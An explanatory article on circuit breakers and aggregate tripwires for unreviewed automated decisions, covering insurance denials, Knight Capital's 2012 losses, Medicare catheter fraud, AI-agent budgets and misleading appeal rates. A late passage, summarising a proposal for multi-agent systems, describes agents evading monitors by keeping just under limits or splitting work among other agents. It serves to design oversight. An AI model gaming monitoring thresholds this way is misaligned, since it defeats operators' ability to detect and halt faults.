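# Circuit breakers and population-level tripwires for automated decisions that nobody reviews one by one

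## What is left to check when nobody reviews each decision?

Automated systems pay or refuse insurance claims, place orders on stock exchanges, remove posts and suspend accounts, often in such numbers that nobody reviews a case before the decision takes effect. The operator can still monitor how many decisions the system makes, how much money they move, how often they are reversed, and what an expert finds when reviewing a random sample. A tripwire is a limit that the operator sets in advance on one of these measures, along with a planned response if it is breached. A circuit breaker is the mechanism that stops or slows processing when that happens. Both can be used whether the decisions come from a machine-learning model or a simple table of billing codes.

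These controls replace per-item review, in which a person examines an individual decision before it takes effect and has the time and authority to change it. A population check is any check on figures for many decisions together. It can show an insurer that something went wrong with Tuesday's claims, but not which claimants should have been paid.

The name "circuit breaker" comes from electrical engineering, where it means a switch that cuts the current when too much flows and, unlike a fuse, can be reset instead of replaced. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which the White House set up to explain the crash, recommended "circuit breaker mechanisms" such as coordinated trading halts, and the exchanges adopted them in October 1988. Programmers later borrowed the term for code that stops calling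 a remote service after repeated failures. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing this pattern. All of these devices respond to a total or a count and do not examine individual trades or calls.

"Circuit breaker" and "tripwire" have other meanings in writing about AI that don't apply here. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses "circuit breaker" for a method of training language models that interrupts harmful internal representations while a model generates text. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a "tripwire" is a test for dangerous behaviour in an AI system. The word can also mean a level of capability at which a developer promises extra safeguards.

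### Volume, speed and cost

Medicare, the American public health insurer for elderly and disabled people, pays more than one billion claims a year. Automated edits check every claim for problems such as missing data and services that do not belong on the same bill. Clinicians and coders generally read the medical records behind less than 1% of claims, according to *Medicare* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Reviewing a full 1% would mean reading about 27,000 files a day. Online platforms make even more decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report their moderation decisions to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which showed 3.8 billion decisions for a recent 180-day period, 43% of them fully automated. That is about nine million automated decisions a day, and spending one minute reviewing each would take about 19,000 eight-hour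 shifts.

Some automated decisions are useless if they have to wait for a person to review them. An automated trading order has to go out in a fraction of a second, and that speed made it possible for the trading firm Knight Capital to lose more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. Health insurers have longer, but nobody has time to read a treatment request if it is answered in real time. A group of insurers pledged in June 2025 to approve more requests this way by 2027, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) from the health policy organisation KFF.

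Reviewing a claim can also cost more than refusing it saves. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on internal documents from the insurer Cigna. Former executives told its reporters that a denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process when a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it. In 2014 Cigna was paying for a certain nerve test without looking at any patient's file. Its staff estimated that if software refused the test for all but certain conditions, Cigna would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Since a real review would have cost more than that, the practical choice was whether to pay or refuse the claims without reading them, and Cigna chose to refuse.

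### Review in name only

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software called PXDX compared the procedure on a bill with a list of accepted diagnoses and marked the mismatches. A doctor signed every resulting refusal, but the doctors signed them in batches. According to documents that ProPublica saw, they signed over 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in all. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 cases in ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

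Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them "incorrect". It says PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings. Patients filed a class action in July 2023, but it has not resolved the dispute. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge granted Cigna partial summary judgment. The case was still open on 12 August 2026, when a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) left two named plaintiffs.

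If ProPublica's account is right, nobody reviewed these claims individually, because the doctors had the authority to change a decision but not the time or the file. The reporters learned this from a monthly spreadsheet of each doctor's case count. A single refusal letter would not have revealed it, since every letter bore a doctor's signature. Operators who rely on human sign-off would benefit from tracking the seconds spent per decision, which is an easy population-level check.

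### Wrongful denials and missed cases

A hypothetical insurer's system decides 20,000 claims a day. It denies 2,000, 100 of them wrongly, and pays the other 18,000. An item is flagged if the system marks it for adverse action or human attention, so the denials are flagged and the payments are unflagged.

The system can wrongly act against someone, here by denying a valid claim, or let a bad case pass, here by making a payment the insurer did not owe. The example gives no number for the wrong payments because an insurer in this position would not know it.

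A wrongful denial has a victim, who receives a letter and stands to gain by objecting. In two years, EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to a press release, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Large American health insurers overturned between 43% and 67% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed in 2025, depending on the market, as KFF found. (Not every reversal is the correction of a mistake. Sometimes the first request lacked a document.)

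Even so, most people who receive a denial never object. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. In Medicare Advantage, the branch of Medicare that private insurers run, 11.5% of denied requests were appealed in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. At Cigna's 5%, the invented insurer would receive 100 appeals a day. If people with a good case were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, only five of the 100 wrongful denials would be appealed. Presumably they are more likely to appeal, at least where they can tell that the denial is wrong, but the number of appeals alone does not show how much more likely.

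Such corrections are usually summarized as an override rate, the share of examined decisions that a person changes, whether in staff review or on appeal. The rate means little unless its denominator is stated. If the insurer reverses 40 of the day's 100 appeals, it has overturned 40% of the appealed denials and 2% of all denials.

Usually nobody complains about a missed case, because the clinic has been paid and the patient has no bill. Medicare's investigators receive some tips from patients and providers, but GAO points out that many improper claims come to light only when someone reads the medical records. Medicare therefore measures its wrong payments by testing claims. This testing put the improper-payment rate of traditional Medicare at 6.55%, or $28.8 billion, in fiscal 2025, according to the *Report to Congress* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Most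 of these errors came from insufficient documentation, so some of the money presumably paid for care that patients did need. An operator of any automated system can run a similar check, called a shadow audit, in which experts review a random sample of decisions, usually unflagged ones, to measure error rather than to decide the cases.

While Cigna paid every claim for a nerve test without reviewing it, its mistakes were payments it should have refused, and these caused no friction with patients. Once it began refusing claims, its mistakes were wrongful denials, and Cigna had predicted a "negative customer experience" in its own presentation. A company that counted only complaints would have concluded that its decisions had got worse, though it had no measure of how many mistakes it was making before.

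### From signal to restart

A circuit breaker for decisions has five parts: a signal, a threshold, a stop, a fallback and a restart. The insurer's signal could be the share of claims denied each day, computed at midnight. If the baseline, the past level against which the insurer judges a change, is 10%, the insurer might set its tripwire at 12%. A breach stops automated processing, and new claims go to the fallback, the interim arrangement for handling them. They might wait in a queue or go to staff, or the insurer might pay them all. None of these is harmless. A queue holds up 20,000 claims a day, and paying every claim avoids wrongful denials but misses the claims that should be denied. Automated processing restarts once someone has found and repaired the cause. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* describes much the same arrangement for machine-learning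 systems, with milder options than a full stop, such as limiting the number of requests or switching to a backup.

How much damage gets through depends on two delays. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the breach of the tripwire, and response delay is the time from the breach to the actual stop. So:

harm before the stop = harmful decisions per hour × (detection delay + response delay)

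Suppose a faulty update at midnight makes the system deny 20 more valid claims an hour. By the next midnight, the 480 extra denials have raised the share of claims denied to 12.4%, and the tripwire trips. If the engineer on duty needs six hours to confirm the fault and stop the system, the fault causes 20 × (24 + 6) = 600 wrongful denials, on top of the usual 100 a day. Stopping the system automatically when the tripwire trips would prevent 120 of those 600. If the same fault begins at noon, the share is only 11.2% at the first midnight, which is too low to trip the tripwire. It trips at the second midnight, 36 hours after the fault began, and the fault causes 840 wrongful denials.

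An hourly check could shorten the wait, but hourly shares vary more by chance, so the same threshold would give the insurer more false alarms. Stock exchanges have faced the same problem. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) saw no evident need for the first market-wide trading halt, on 27 October 1997.

The formula is rough. It treats all harmful decisions as equally bad and their rate as constant. It also leaves out the harm the fallback causes and any harm that lasts after the stop, such as a bill a patient has already paid.

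Engineers who keep websites running have used a similar sum for years. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a guide by a Google engineer, adds the time to detect an outage to the time to repair it, and also takes into account how many users it affects and how often it recurs. If the logs behind an alert arrive five minutes late, every detection comes five minutes late. Automation shortens the repair, but even an automatic switch to another region takes time to have an effect. In one of the guide's sample risks, most of the harm falls in the detection delay, as with the invented insurer, because a new release that breaks a small set of requests goes unnoticed for a day and then takes only a quick rollback to fix.

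That delay depends heavily on the signal, and appeals are a slow one. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test early in 2022. He lost a first appeal in April and won before an outside reviewer in late June, according to ProPublica. If an insurer waited for outcomes like his, a fault that caused 20 wrongful denials an hour would run for about five months and cause about 73,000 of them.

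Billing figures can change much sooner, whether or not anyone complains. In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. The agency that runs Medicare searches its claims for billing spikes and other anomalies. It suspended payments to the 15 suppliers, which it says held back over 99% of the money. This population check was not an automatic stop, since the agency uses such anomalies as leads for investigators. GAO reports that for fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the agency credits payment suspensions with preventing $2.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, and the review of individual claims before payment with preventing $27 million. The figure for suspensions is a projection of what the suppliers would otherwise have received, so the real gap may be narrower, though only a very large error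 would close it.

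## Which changes in volume and cost show that something is wrong?

An operator can find many faults without knowing which decisions were correct. The system's logs record how many decisions it makes, how much it pays and to whom, and how often it does the same thing twice, and these figures are available within minutes. They also change for legitimate reasons, so whoever responds to a tripwire has to know what else could have changed them.

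### What to count

The hypothetical insurer with 20,000 claims a day decides about 830 an hour. If that number doubles, a clinic's software may have sent the same file twice, someone may be submitting invented claims in bulk, or it may be the Monday after a public holiday. Comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks removes most calendar effects, but a new corporate customer whose employees all start claiming on 1 January will still cause a jump. A fall matters as much as a rise. If no decisions come out between two and three in the afternoon, the queue is almost certainly stuck, and a tripwire with only an upper limit would not detect it.

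A fault inside the system can change the share of decisions that end in each outcome. If an update drops the field that holds the diagnosis, denials might jump from 10% to 40% while the hourly number of decisions stays flat. A change in the incoming cases can also shift these shares. Suppose a large clinic's connection fails and 4,000 routine claims, all of which the insurer would have paid, never arrive. The usual 2,000 denials now make up 12.5% of 16,000 decisions, which sets off the insurer's 12% tripwire even though the system treats every claim as it did the day before. In this case, the drop from 20,000 decisions to 16,000 shows that the share rose because claims were missing.

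A change in the average payment per case can show that some payments are the wrong size. If the average is $200 and a mix-up of units multiplies 1% of payments by ten, the insurer loses an extra $324,000 a day. The average rises only to $218, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation, so it helps to watch the largest payments as well. When a rise is harmless, the cause is usually a new and expensive treatment. Tracking the total paid to each recipient can reveal a few providers who collect far more than they used to. A twentyfold jump in one clinic's payments, from $10,000 a day to $200,000, adds only about 5% to the insurer's total but is obvious in the clinic's own figures. The clinic may be committing fraud, or it may have merged with 19 others and kept its billing number.

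Some outputs must match or stay within a system's inputs, whatever the season. An insurer should make one decision per claim and never pay more than the provider billed. A broker should not buy more shares than its customers ordered. Comparing outputs with inputs needs no history, so the check works on a system's first day. Most harmless mismatches come from bookkeeping. A claim may arrive before midnight and be decided after, or the insurer may pay one claim in two parts. These differences are small and settle within a day or so, and the operator can allow for them.

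Repeated identical actions, such as paying the same amount to the same account or sending the same request again and again, suggest that a program is stuck or has no record of what it has already done. Many legitimate actions also repeat. A dialysis patient has the same treatment at the same price three times a week, and a program that waits for a file may check every ten seconds whether it has arrived. A good duplicate check therefore compares something that should differ between legitimate actions, such as the treatment date or invoice number.

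### Fixed caps and tests for unusual change

An operator can turn any of these signals into a tripwire with either a fixed cap or a test for unusual change. A fixed cap, such as a maximum of $6 million in payments a day, doesn't depend on past figures. A test for unusual change compares the current figure with its own baseline, and should allow larger changes for figures that vary more by chance.

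The cap is simple, and the operator can base it on the largest loss it could survive. But the cap has to be higher than the total for the busiest legitimate day, so it misses smaller faults. The insurer normally pays $3.6 million a day, so the clinic's extra $190,000 would not bring the total close to a $6 million cap. Comparing each provider with its own history would flag the clinic on the first day.

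The cap is better at catching gradual change. If wrongful payments push the total up by 2% a week, a test that compares each week with the previous one and tolerates 5% will never trip, because the baseline rises along with the fault. The total will breach the cap, but only after 26 weeks, when it reaches $6 million. An operator can use both tests on the same figure at almost no extra cost. Caps do need updating, since legitimate growth of 2% a week would breach the cap in the same week.

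### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in the United States, with about 10% of all trading in listed shares. The American securities regulator investigated its collapse in share trading on 1 August 2012, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is a detailed account of which controls existed and why none of them stopped the losses. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

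Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 without deleting it, so on the eighth server the flag still switched it on. Power Peg had originally kept a running count of the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. As a result, on 1 August the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

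In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of more than $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

Several controls were in place that morning:

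| Control at Knight | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Price cap on each order, 9.5% from the best market price | It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 did |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | Knight had not linked it to any automatic stop |
| PMON, a monitor showing positions | It displayed no limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy |
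| 97 automatic e-mails before the opening, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they came in |
| Automatic shutdown at a set loss | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

The last row shows that Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. It had not put one on the router.

According to the SEC, Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Counting orders would not be enough, because the router's job was to turn one order into several. The 212 customer orders led to four million executions, nearly 19,000 each, but somebody would have had to decide in advance how many were too many. Counting shares works better, because however the router splits an order for 500 shares, the trades should never add up to more than 500. Knight traded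 397 million shares, an average of almost 1.9 million per customer order, and these were small retail orders. A breaker that compared shares traded with shares ordered would have tripped at the first excess trade. Another part of Knight's order system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information.

The $2 million limit would have worked nearly as well. Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so at an even pace the account would have passed its limit within the first second. If stopping the trading had taken another ten seconds, Knight would have been left with about $27 million in shares and, at the same rate of loss, would have lost just under $2 million. These figures are rough, since the positions may not have grown evenly and some orders would already have been on their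 way to the exchanges, but almost any correction would still leave the loss far below the actual $460 million.

Knight's surge in orders was much clearer in individual stocks than it would have been in a total count for its router, SMARS. The router normally handled 1% or more of all trading in listed American shares, and the market is busy when it opens. In 37 stocks, Knight's erroneous trades made up more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. A large legitimate order in a thinly traded stock could have a similar effect, but this would be very unlikely to happen in 37 stocks at once.

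When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up on PMON. The positions were in an account that held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from, and Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which brought Power Peg back on those servers as well and made the losses worse. People spotted the fault early, and most of the damage happened during the response delay. With an automatic stop, nobody would have needed to understand the fault before trading was halted.

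The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have such controls. The rule requires fixed caps on a firm's total exposure and checks that block orders of the wrong size or price and orders that look like duplicates. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule after listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, but they had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks sent out automated price quotes based on leftover test data. It changed that system to stop quoting after a trade but left its other systems as they were.

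### Catheters that nobody ordered

Money went out far more slowly in Medicare's catheter case than at Knight. *Mitigating the Impact of Significant, Anomalous, and Highly Suspect Billing Activity* (2024), a rule from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports that CMS detected a suspicious increase in billing for urinary catheters in early 2023. According to the rule, claims under one billing code rose by 163% between 2022 and 2023, claims under another rose by more than 5,000%, and a relatively small number of suppliers submitted most of these claims. BenefitsPRO (2024) reported that the number of patients in whose names suppliers billed catheters rose from about 50,000 to more than 450,000.

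The two codes accounted for less than 0.1% of traditional Medicare's spending in every year from 2016 to 2022 and only about 1% in 2023, so a cap on Medicare's total spending would have been useless against the rise. The same rise was very large when measured by billing code or by supplier.

The rise alone did not prove fraud, and CMS looked for other explanations. Billing under a new code would naturally grow fast, for example, but neither of these codes was new. CMS's fact sheet on the same rule, *Final Rule on Mitigating the Impact of Significant, Anomalous, and Highly Suspect* (2024), reports that the investigation then established that no physician had ordered the catheters. Establishing this required evidence from outside the billing figures.

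It is less clear who noticed first, because several parties take some of the credit. CMS says it detected the increase itself. The Justice Department credits its own data analysts "and its partners" in a June 2025 announcement, republished as CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025). Accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for what their patients cost Medicare, also gave warnings. According to Fierce Healthcare's *'A giant unknown'*, their association said its members began reporting suspicious catheter bills in December and were "probably the first to know outside of government". These accounts are compatible if CMS saw the increase early in 2023 and told nobody. As late as February 2024, the head of Medicare's anti-fraud centre declined to tell reporters whether the agency had held back any catheter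 payments.

CMS had stopped the payments, but the claims kept coming, and the care organisations' accounts still count a suspended payment as spending. To them, the money would have seemed to be going out all year. That could plausibly explain an alarm in December about a problem the agency had apparently dealt with months before. An operator that blocks payments only after the decisions have been made should expect its volume figures to look just as bad afterwards.

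The Justice Department's figures show how well the stop worked. The department accuses a transnational organisation of buying dozens of medical supply companies and using the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to submit $10.6 billion in claims for catheters and other equipment. Medicare was due to pay about $4.45 billion of this but paid about $41 million, and the remaining $4.41 billion went into escrow. These are allegations, and the larger sums cover more than the 15 catheter suppliers in GAO's account. If the $4.45 billion had been spread evenly over a year, $41 million would be between three and four days' worth. CMS probably took longer than that to react, because such schemes start small.

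The stop didn't apply to the supplemental insurance that many Medicare patients have for the part of the bill that Medicare doesn't cover. These insurers paid out about $900 million, more than twenty times the losses on payments that the circuit breaker could stop. They may have paid because a suspended claim is one that Medicare has already approved for payment.

CMS calls billing suspect when it rises significantly, has a national or regional effect, departs from past trends and has no reasonable explanation in policy, supply or demand. The test sets no numerical threshold, so much depends on who judges the explanation. A third catheter code rose by about 16% in the same year, which CMS decided was too small to qualify. CMS also cleared a rise in spending on skin substitutes, materials that doctors place on wounds that will not heal. It said new products and differences in local coverage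 rules had made them more available. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reported that a group of organisations accepted some of the spending as appropriate wound care but believed much of it was wasteful or fraudulent. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against seven people over $1.1 billion in claims for wound grafts of this type. Both explanations could be true of different bills, in which case legitimate growth would have hidden wasteful or fraudulent claims in the same total.

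Spending under one of the two original catheter codes has since surged again. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, found that it rose in every state from 2024 to 2025, in some to more than 50 times the previous level. This may be new fraud, but the billing figures aren't enough to tell. In January 2026 CMS introduced separate codes for some of the catheters, so spending under the old code may well fall without any change in what patients receive. Anyone who compares 2026 with 2025 will first have to add up spending under the old and new codes.

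*The $10B fraud warning for ASC physicians* (Becker's ASC) reports that a dedicated CMS centre for finding suspect billing and suspending payments held back $2.1 billion in its first year from March 2025, more than $1.9 billion of it for medical equipment. Across Medicare as a whole, CMS suspended $5.7 billion in suspected fraudulent payments in 2025, according to testimony to Congress by Brandt (2026). Neither total shows how much of the money belonged to honest suppliers, so nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate from them.

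### Spending limits for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, deciding what to do at each one, such as searching a database or sending a message. The operator pays for each call to the model, so spending also measures activity. Suppose a firm gives its agents 500 tasks a day. A typical run takes 40 calls at five cents each, so a run costs $2 and the firm spends $1,000 a day.

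Suppose an agent gets stuck on a tool that keeps returning an error, and it retries 20 times a minute. This costs $1 a minute, or $600 if nobody looks for ten hours. A budget of $10 per run would stop it after ten minutes. In practice the cost per call often grows, because the model has to process a longer and longer record of its earlier steps. The same budget will sometimes stop an agent that is making good progress on an unusually hard task.

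Now suppose that a scheduling fault starts every task ten times. The firm pays for 5,000 runs a day instead of 500, but each still costs no more than the usual $2, so the limit per run doesn't trip. A daily budget of $2,000 runs out after nearly five hours, and then the legitimate tasks stop as well. Spending normally averages about 70 cents a minute and has now risen to $7, so a limit of $3 a minute would trip almost at once. It might also trip at nine every morning, when the staff arrive and hand out their tasks. The firm could avoid that by measuring over ten minutes instead of one, but it would then take longer to detect a fault.

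Loop detection looks for repetition directly. A simple version stops an agent after it makes the same call with the same inputs, say, five times in a row. This would also stop an agent that is waiting for a file and properly checks for it every minute, so the operator can exempt calls whose purpose is to wait and put a time limit on them instead. The simple version would miss an agent that rewords the same failed search each time. Comparing the results as well as the calls helps with this, since ten differently worded searches that all return the same error are still a loop.

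Where the limit sits matters as much as its size. A billing alert is a message to a person after the spending has happened, based on usage figures that may be hours old. With the scheduling fault, the firm spends about $417 an hour. If the figures are eight hours late and someone needs another hour to respond, it spends a further $3,750 or so after crossing the threshold. A check before each call can refuse the call instead. The condition is:

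money spent + money reserved for calls in progress + highest possible price of the next call ≤ budget

The operator can calculate the highest possible price in advance from the price per unit of text and a limit on the answer's length. Reserving that money matters when many agents share one budget. If a hundred agents check the budget at the same moment and each sees one dollar left, together they can spend a hundred dollars. At Knight, PMON showed positions only after the trades, much like a billing alert, and some trading groups had position limits that did not account for outstanding orders, much like a budget that does not reserve money for pending requests.

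A budget limits only what the firm pays for the model. An agent that wrongly refunds $50,000 to a customer may use a single five-cent call to do it. Firms that let agents move money or delete records therefore need separate caps on those actions, such as refunds per hour.

### Tests and proposals for agent circuit breakers

Published tests of circuit breakers for agents are still rare and small. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, describes her company's product, which sits between AI agents and checks the work they pass to one another against written rules. It includes a circuit breaker for agents that fail persistently. Tested separately, the breaker never tripped on a healthy series of agents and always tripped on one set up to fail chronically. Stopping the failing agent cost about 37% less than letting it run.

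Elina calls these "targeted mechanism tests" and warns that they do not validate every part of the product equally. That caution is appropriate, because an agent built to fail every time is about the easiest fault to detect, and the test doesn't cover the harder case of an agent that fails every fifth time. The saving is also weak evidence of benefit, since stopping any agent saves money, even one that was doing its job.

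This mattered in the product's main evaluation, which covered six simulated workflows such as insurance claims and hospital triage. The paper's first version reported better results with the product in all six. An audit then found that the scoring for three of them had counted every early halt as a prevented error. Elina read all 94 halts by hand and found that 35 were false alarms on correct work. In 22 of those, the circuit breaker's record of failures had carried over from previous trials and switched the checks to their strictest level. The checks then rejected correct work for lacking a source label it actually had. If the false alarms count as failed work, the agents did worse with the product than without it in four of the six workflows. Much of the saving first reported for two of the workflows came from stopping correct work. Elina has since corrected the defects and replayed the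 saved results, but has not yet reported a new live test.

A breaker's memory can therefore cause faults. The breaker has to store recent failures to trip, and someone has to decide when to clear them. The separate test recorded no false trips, which is accurate for the conditions of that test but would have been a poor guide to false trips in the workflows.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers a future economy in which large numbers of AI agents trade services with one another. It proposes circuit breakers that respond to signals such as a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or a high rate of newly created tools. These changes in volume or concentration can also have innocent causes. A useful new service, for example, would attract a burst of transactions too.

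The proposed response comes in tiers. The mildest is to raise the price of each transaction or limit the number of requests for the fastest agents, or for one part of the market. The most severe is to pause all non-essential activity in the whole system. Every halt triggers an analysis, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified the anomaly and, where necessary, contained it. Because the response is tiered, a false alarm might slow a popular service for an hour while people investigate, instead of shutting it down.

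This is a design proposal, and it leaves the numbers to whoever builds the system. Unlike a single-agent budget, it has to deal with the possibility that an agent has handed parts of its task to other agents, which will carry on after the first one stops. Tomašev and colleagues want the system to track every sub-task an agent has delegated, so that a halt can reach them all. They also want to withhold details of the monitoring from the agents, to prevent them from gaming it. An agent that knew the limit was 100 transactions a minute, for instance, could make 99, or split the work among ten agents that each stay well below the limit. Adding up transactions by owner would prevent the second tactic, and the proposal would make this possible by tying every agent's identity to a verified legal owner.

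## What does the rate of overridden decisions tell, and when does it mislead?

Volume and cost can show that a system has changed, but a steady system may be wrong about the same kind of case every day. Override rates look more promising because each override means a person disagreed with a decision. However, three different rates have similar names. The staff override rate is the share of examined decisions that the operator's own staff change. The appeal success rate is the share of appeals that succeed. The overall reversal rate is successful appeals as a share of all decisions, including those nobody appealed.

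Each of these can change while the system makes the same number of mistakes. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's staff review the 200 denials a day that the system is least sure of, and override 24 of them, or 12%. The insurer then hires more people, who review another 200 clearer cases a day. If staff override only four of those, the override rate drops to 7% (28 of 400).

The overall reversal rate depends on how many easy cases are in the total. Some American insurers have what KFF calls "gold card" programmes, which let doctors skip requesting approval if the insurer nearly always grants it. This removes many routine approvals from the denominator, so the same number of successful appeals becomes a larger share of all decisions.

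### Who appeals

The appeal success rate depends on who appeals. The insurer denies 2,000 claims a day, 100 of them wrongly. Suppose 20% of the wrongly denied patients appeal and 90% of their appeals succeed. Of the 1,900 rightly denied patients, 5% appeal and 10% of their appeals succeed, perhaps because the insurer gives them the benefit of the doubt. On an average day, the insurer then receives 115 appeals (20 + 95), of which 27.5 (18 + 9.5), or about 24%, succeed.

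Now a fault doubles the wrong denials to 200 and makes the system pay 100 claims it should have denied. Total denials stay at 2,000, so the tripwire on the share of claims denied does not trip, but the appeal success rate rises to about 35%.

But suppose the insurer introduces a longer appeal form in the same week, and only 5% of the wrongly denied patients now complete it. The success rate falls to 18%, below where it started. A manager who looked only at this figure would conclude the decisions had improved.

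| What changes | Wrong denials | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeal success rate | Share of all 20,000 decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 115 | 27.5 | 24% | 0.14% |
| Wrong denials double | 200 | 130 | 45 | 35% | 0.23% |
| Wrong denials double and the form gets harder | 200 | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.09% |
| Wrongly denied patients become twice as likely to appeal | 100 | 135 | 45.5 | 34% | 0.23% |
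| Rightly denied patients become twice as likely to appeal | 100 | 210 | 37 | 18% | 0.19% |

The insurer can see every column except the number of wrong denials. Without that column, a doubling of errors looks almost the same as the effect of a leaflet that persuades more wrongly denied patients to appeal.

The harder form makes the success rate misleading because it discourages wrongly denied patients more than the others. This could happen if most of the weak appeals came from clinics whose billing staff appeal every denial and don't mind a long form. If the form had cut both groups' appeals to a quarter, the success rate would have stayed at 35%, and the number of appeals would have dropped from 130 to about 33.

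### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests for prior authorization, which is approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. They denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those, according to KFF. That is about 380,000 overturned denials, or 9% of all denials and 0.7% of all requests. A critic who quotes 81% and an insurer who quotes 0.7% are both correct, because the first figure is a share of appealed denials and the second is a share of all requests.

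None of these percentages is the share of denials that were wrong, because 88.5% of denials were never reviewed again. Assuming every overturned denial was a mistake, that share could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unreviewed denials were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few services. In 2022, patients or providers appealed 1.5% of its denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain hospital outpatient services, they appealed 6.6% of denials and won 22.2% of those appeals. The equipment figures could mean that people appealed only when they had a strong case, but people appealed a smaller share of outpatient denials than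 ambulance denials and still won less often. The share of denials that were wrong may also have differed among the three services.

In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the success rate of appeals stayed above 80% every year. If people with the strongest cases had already been appealing, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped. The continued high rate suggests that many people who still don't appeal have cases about as good as those who do, although insurers may also have started making more mistakes.

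Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. At Kaiser, 1.6% of denials were appealed, and the insurer overturned 51.0% of those. Centene overturned 95.5% of its appealed denials. Centene may make more mistakes, or it may concede appeals more readily. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle some disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

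The drop from 80.7% to KFF's 2025 figure of 67% doesn't show that insurers improved, because the two figures aren't comparable. The newer one covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, and KFF weighted the insurers by their number of members. Weighting by the number of appeals would have been closer to the older method, but insurers have to publish only percentages. An insurer that reports a success rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the counts and use standard denominators.

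The rate can also depend on what happens after an appeal fails. A Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds a denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, and plans from the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review, and their success rates were 47% and 43%. KFF reports that the health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review leads Medicare Advantage insurers to examine first appeals more carefully. If that is right, a higher success rate partly reflects better handling of appeals.

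### Appeals against platforms

EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and 30% of those appeals succeeded. The European Commission does not give the total number of decisions for that period, but at the recent pace in its transparency database, platforms would make about 15 billion in two years. Users would then have appealed about 1% of decisions, and platforms would have reversed about 0.3%. These percentages are rough because the pace has probably varied and the database may cover more platforms than the appeal figures do.

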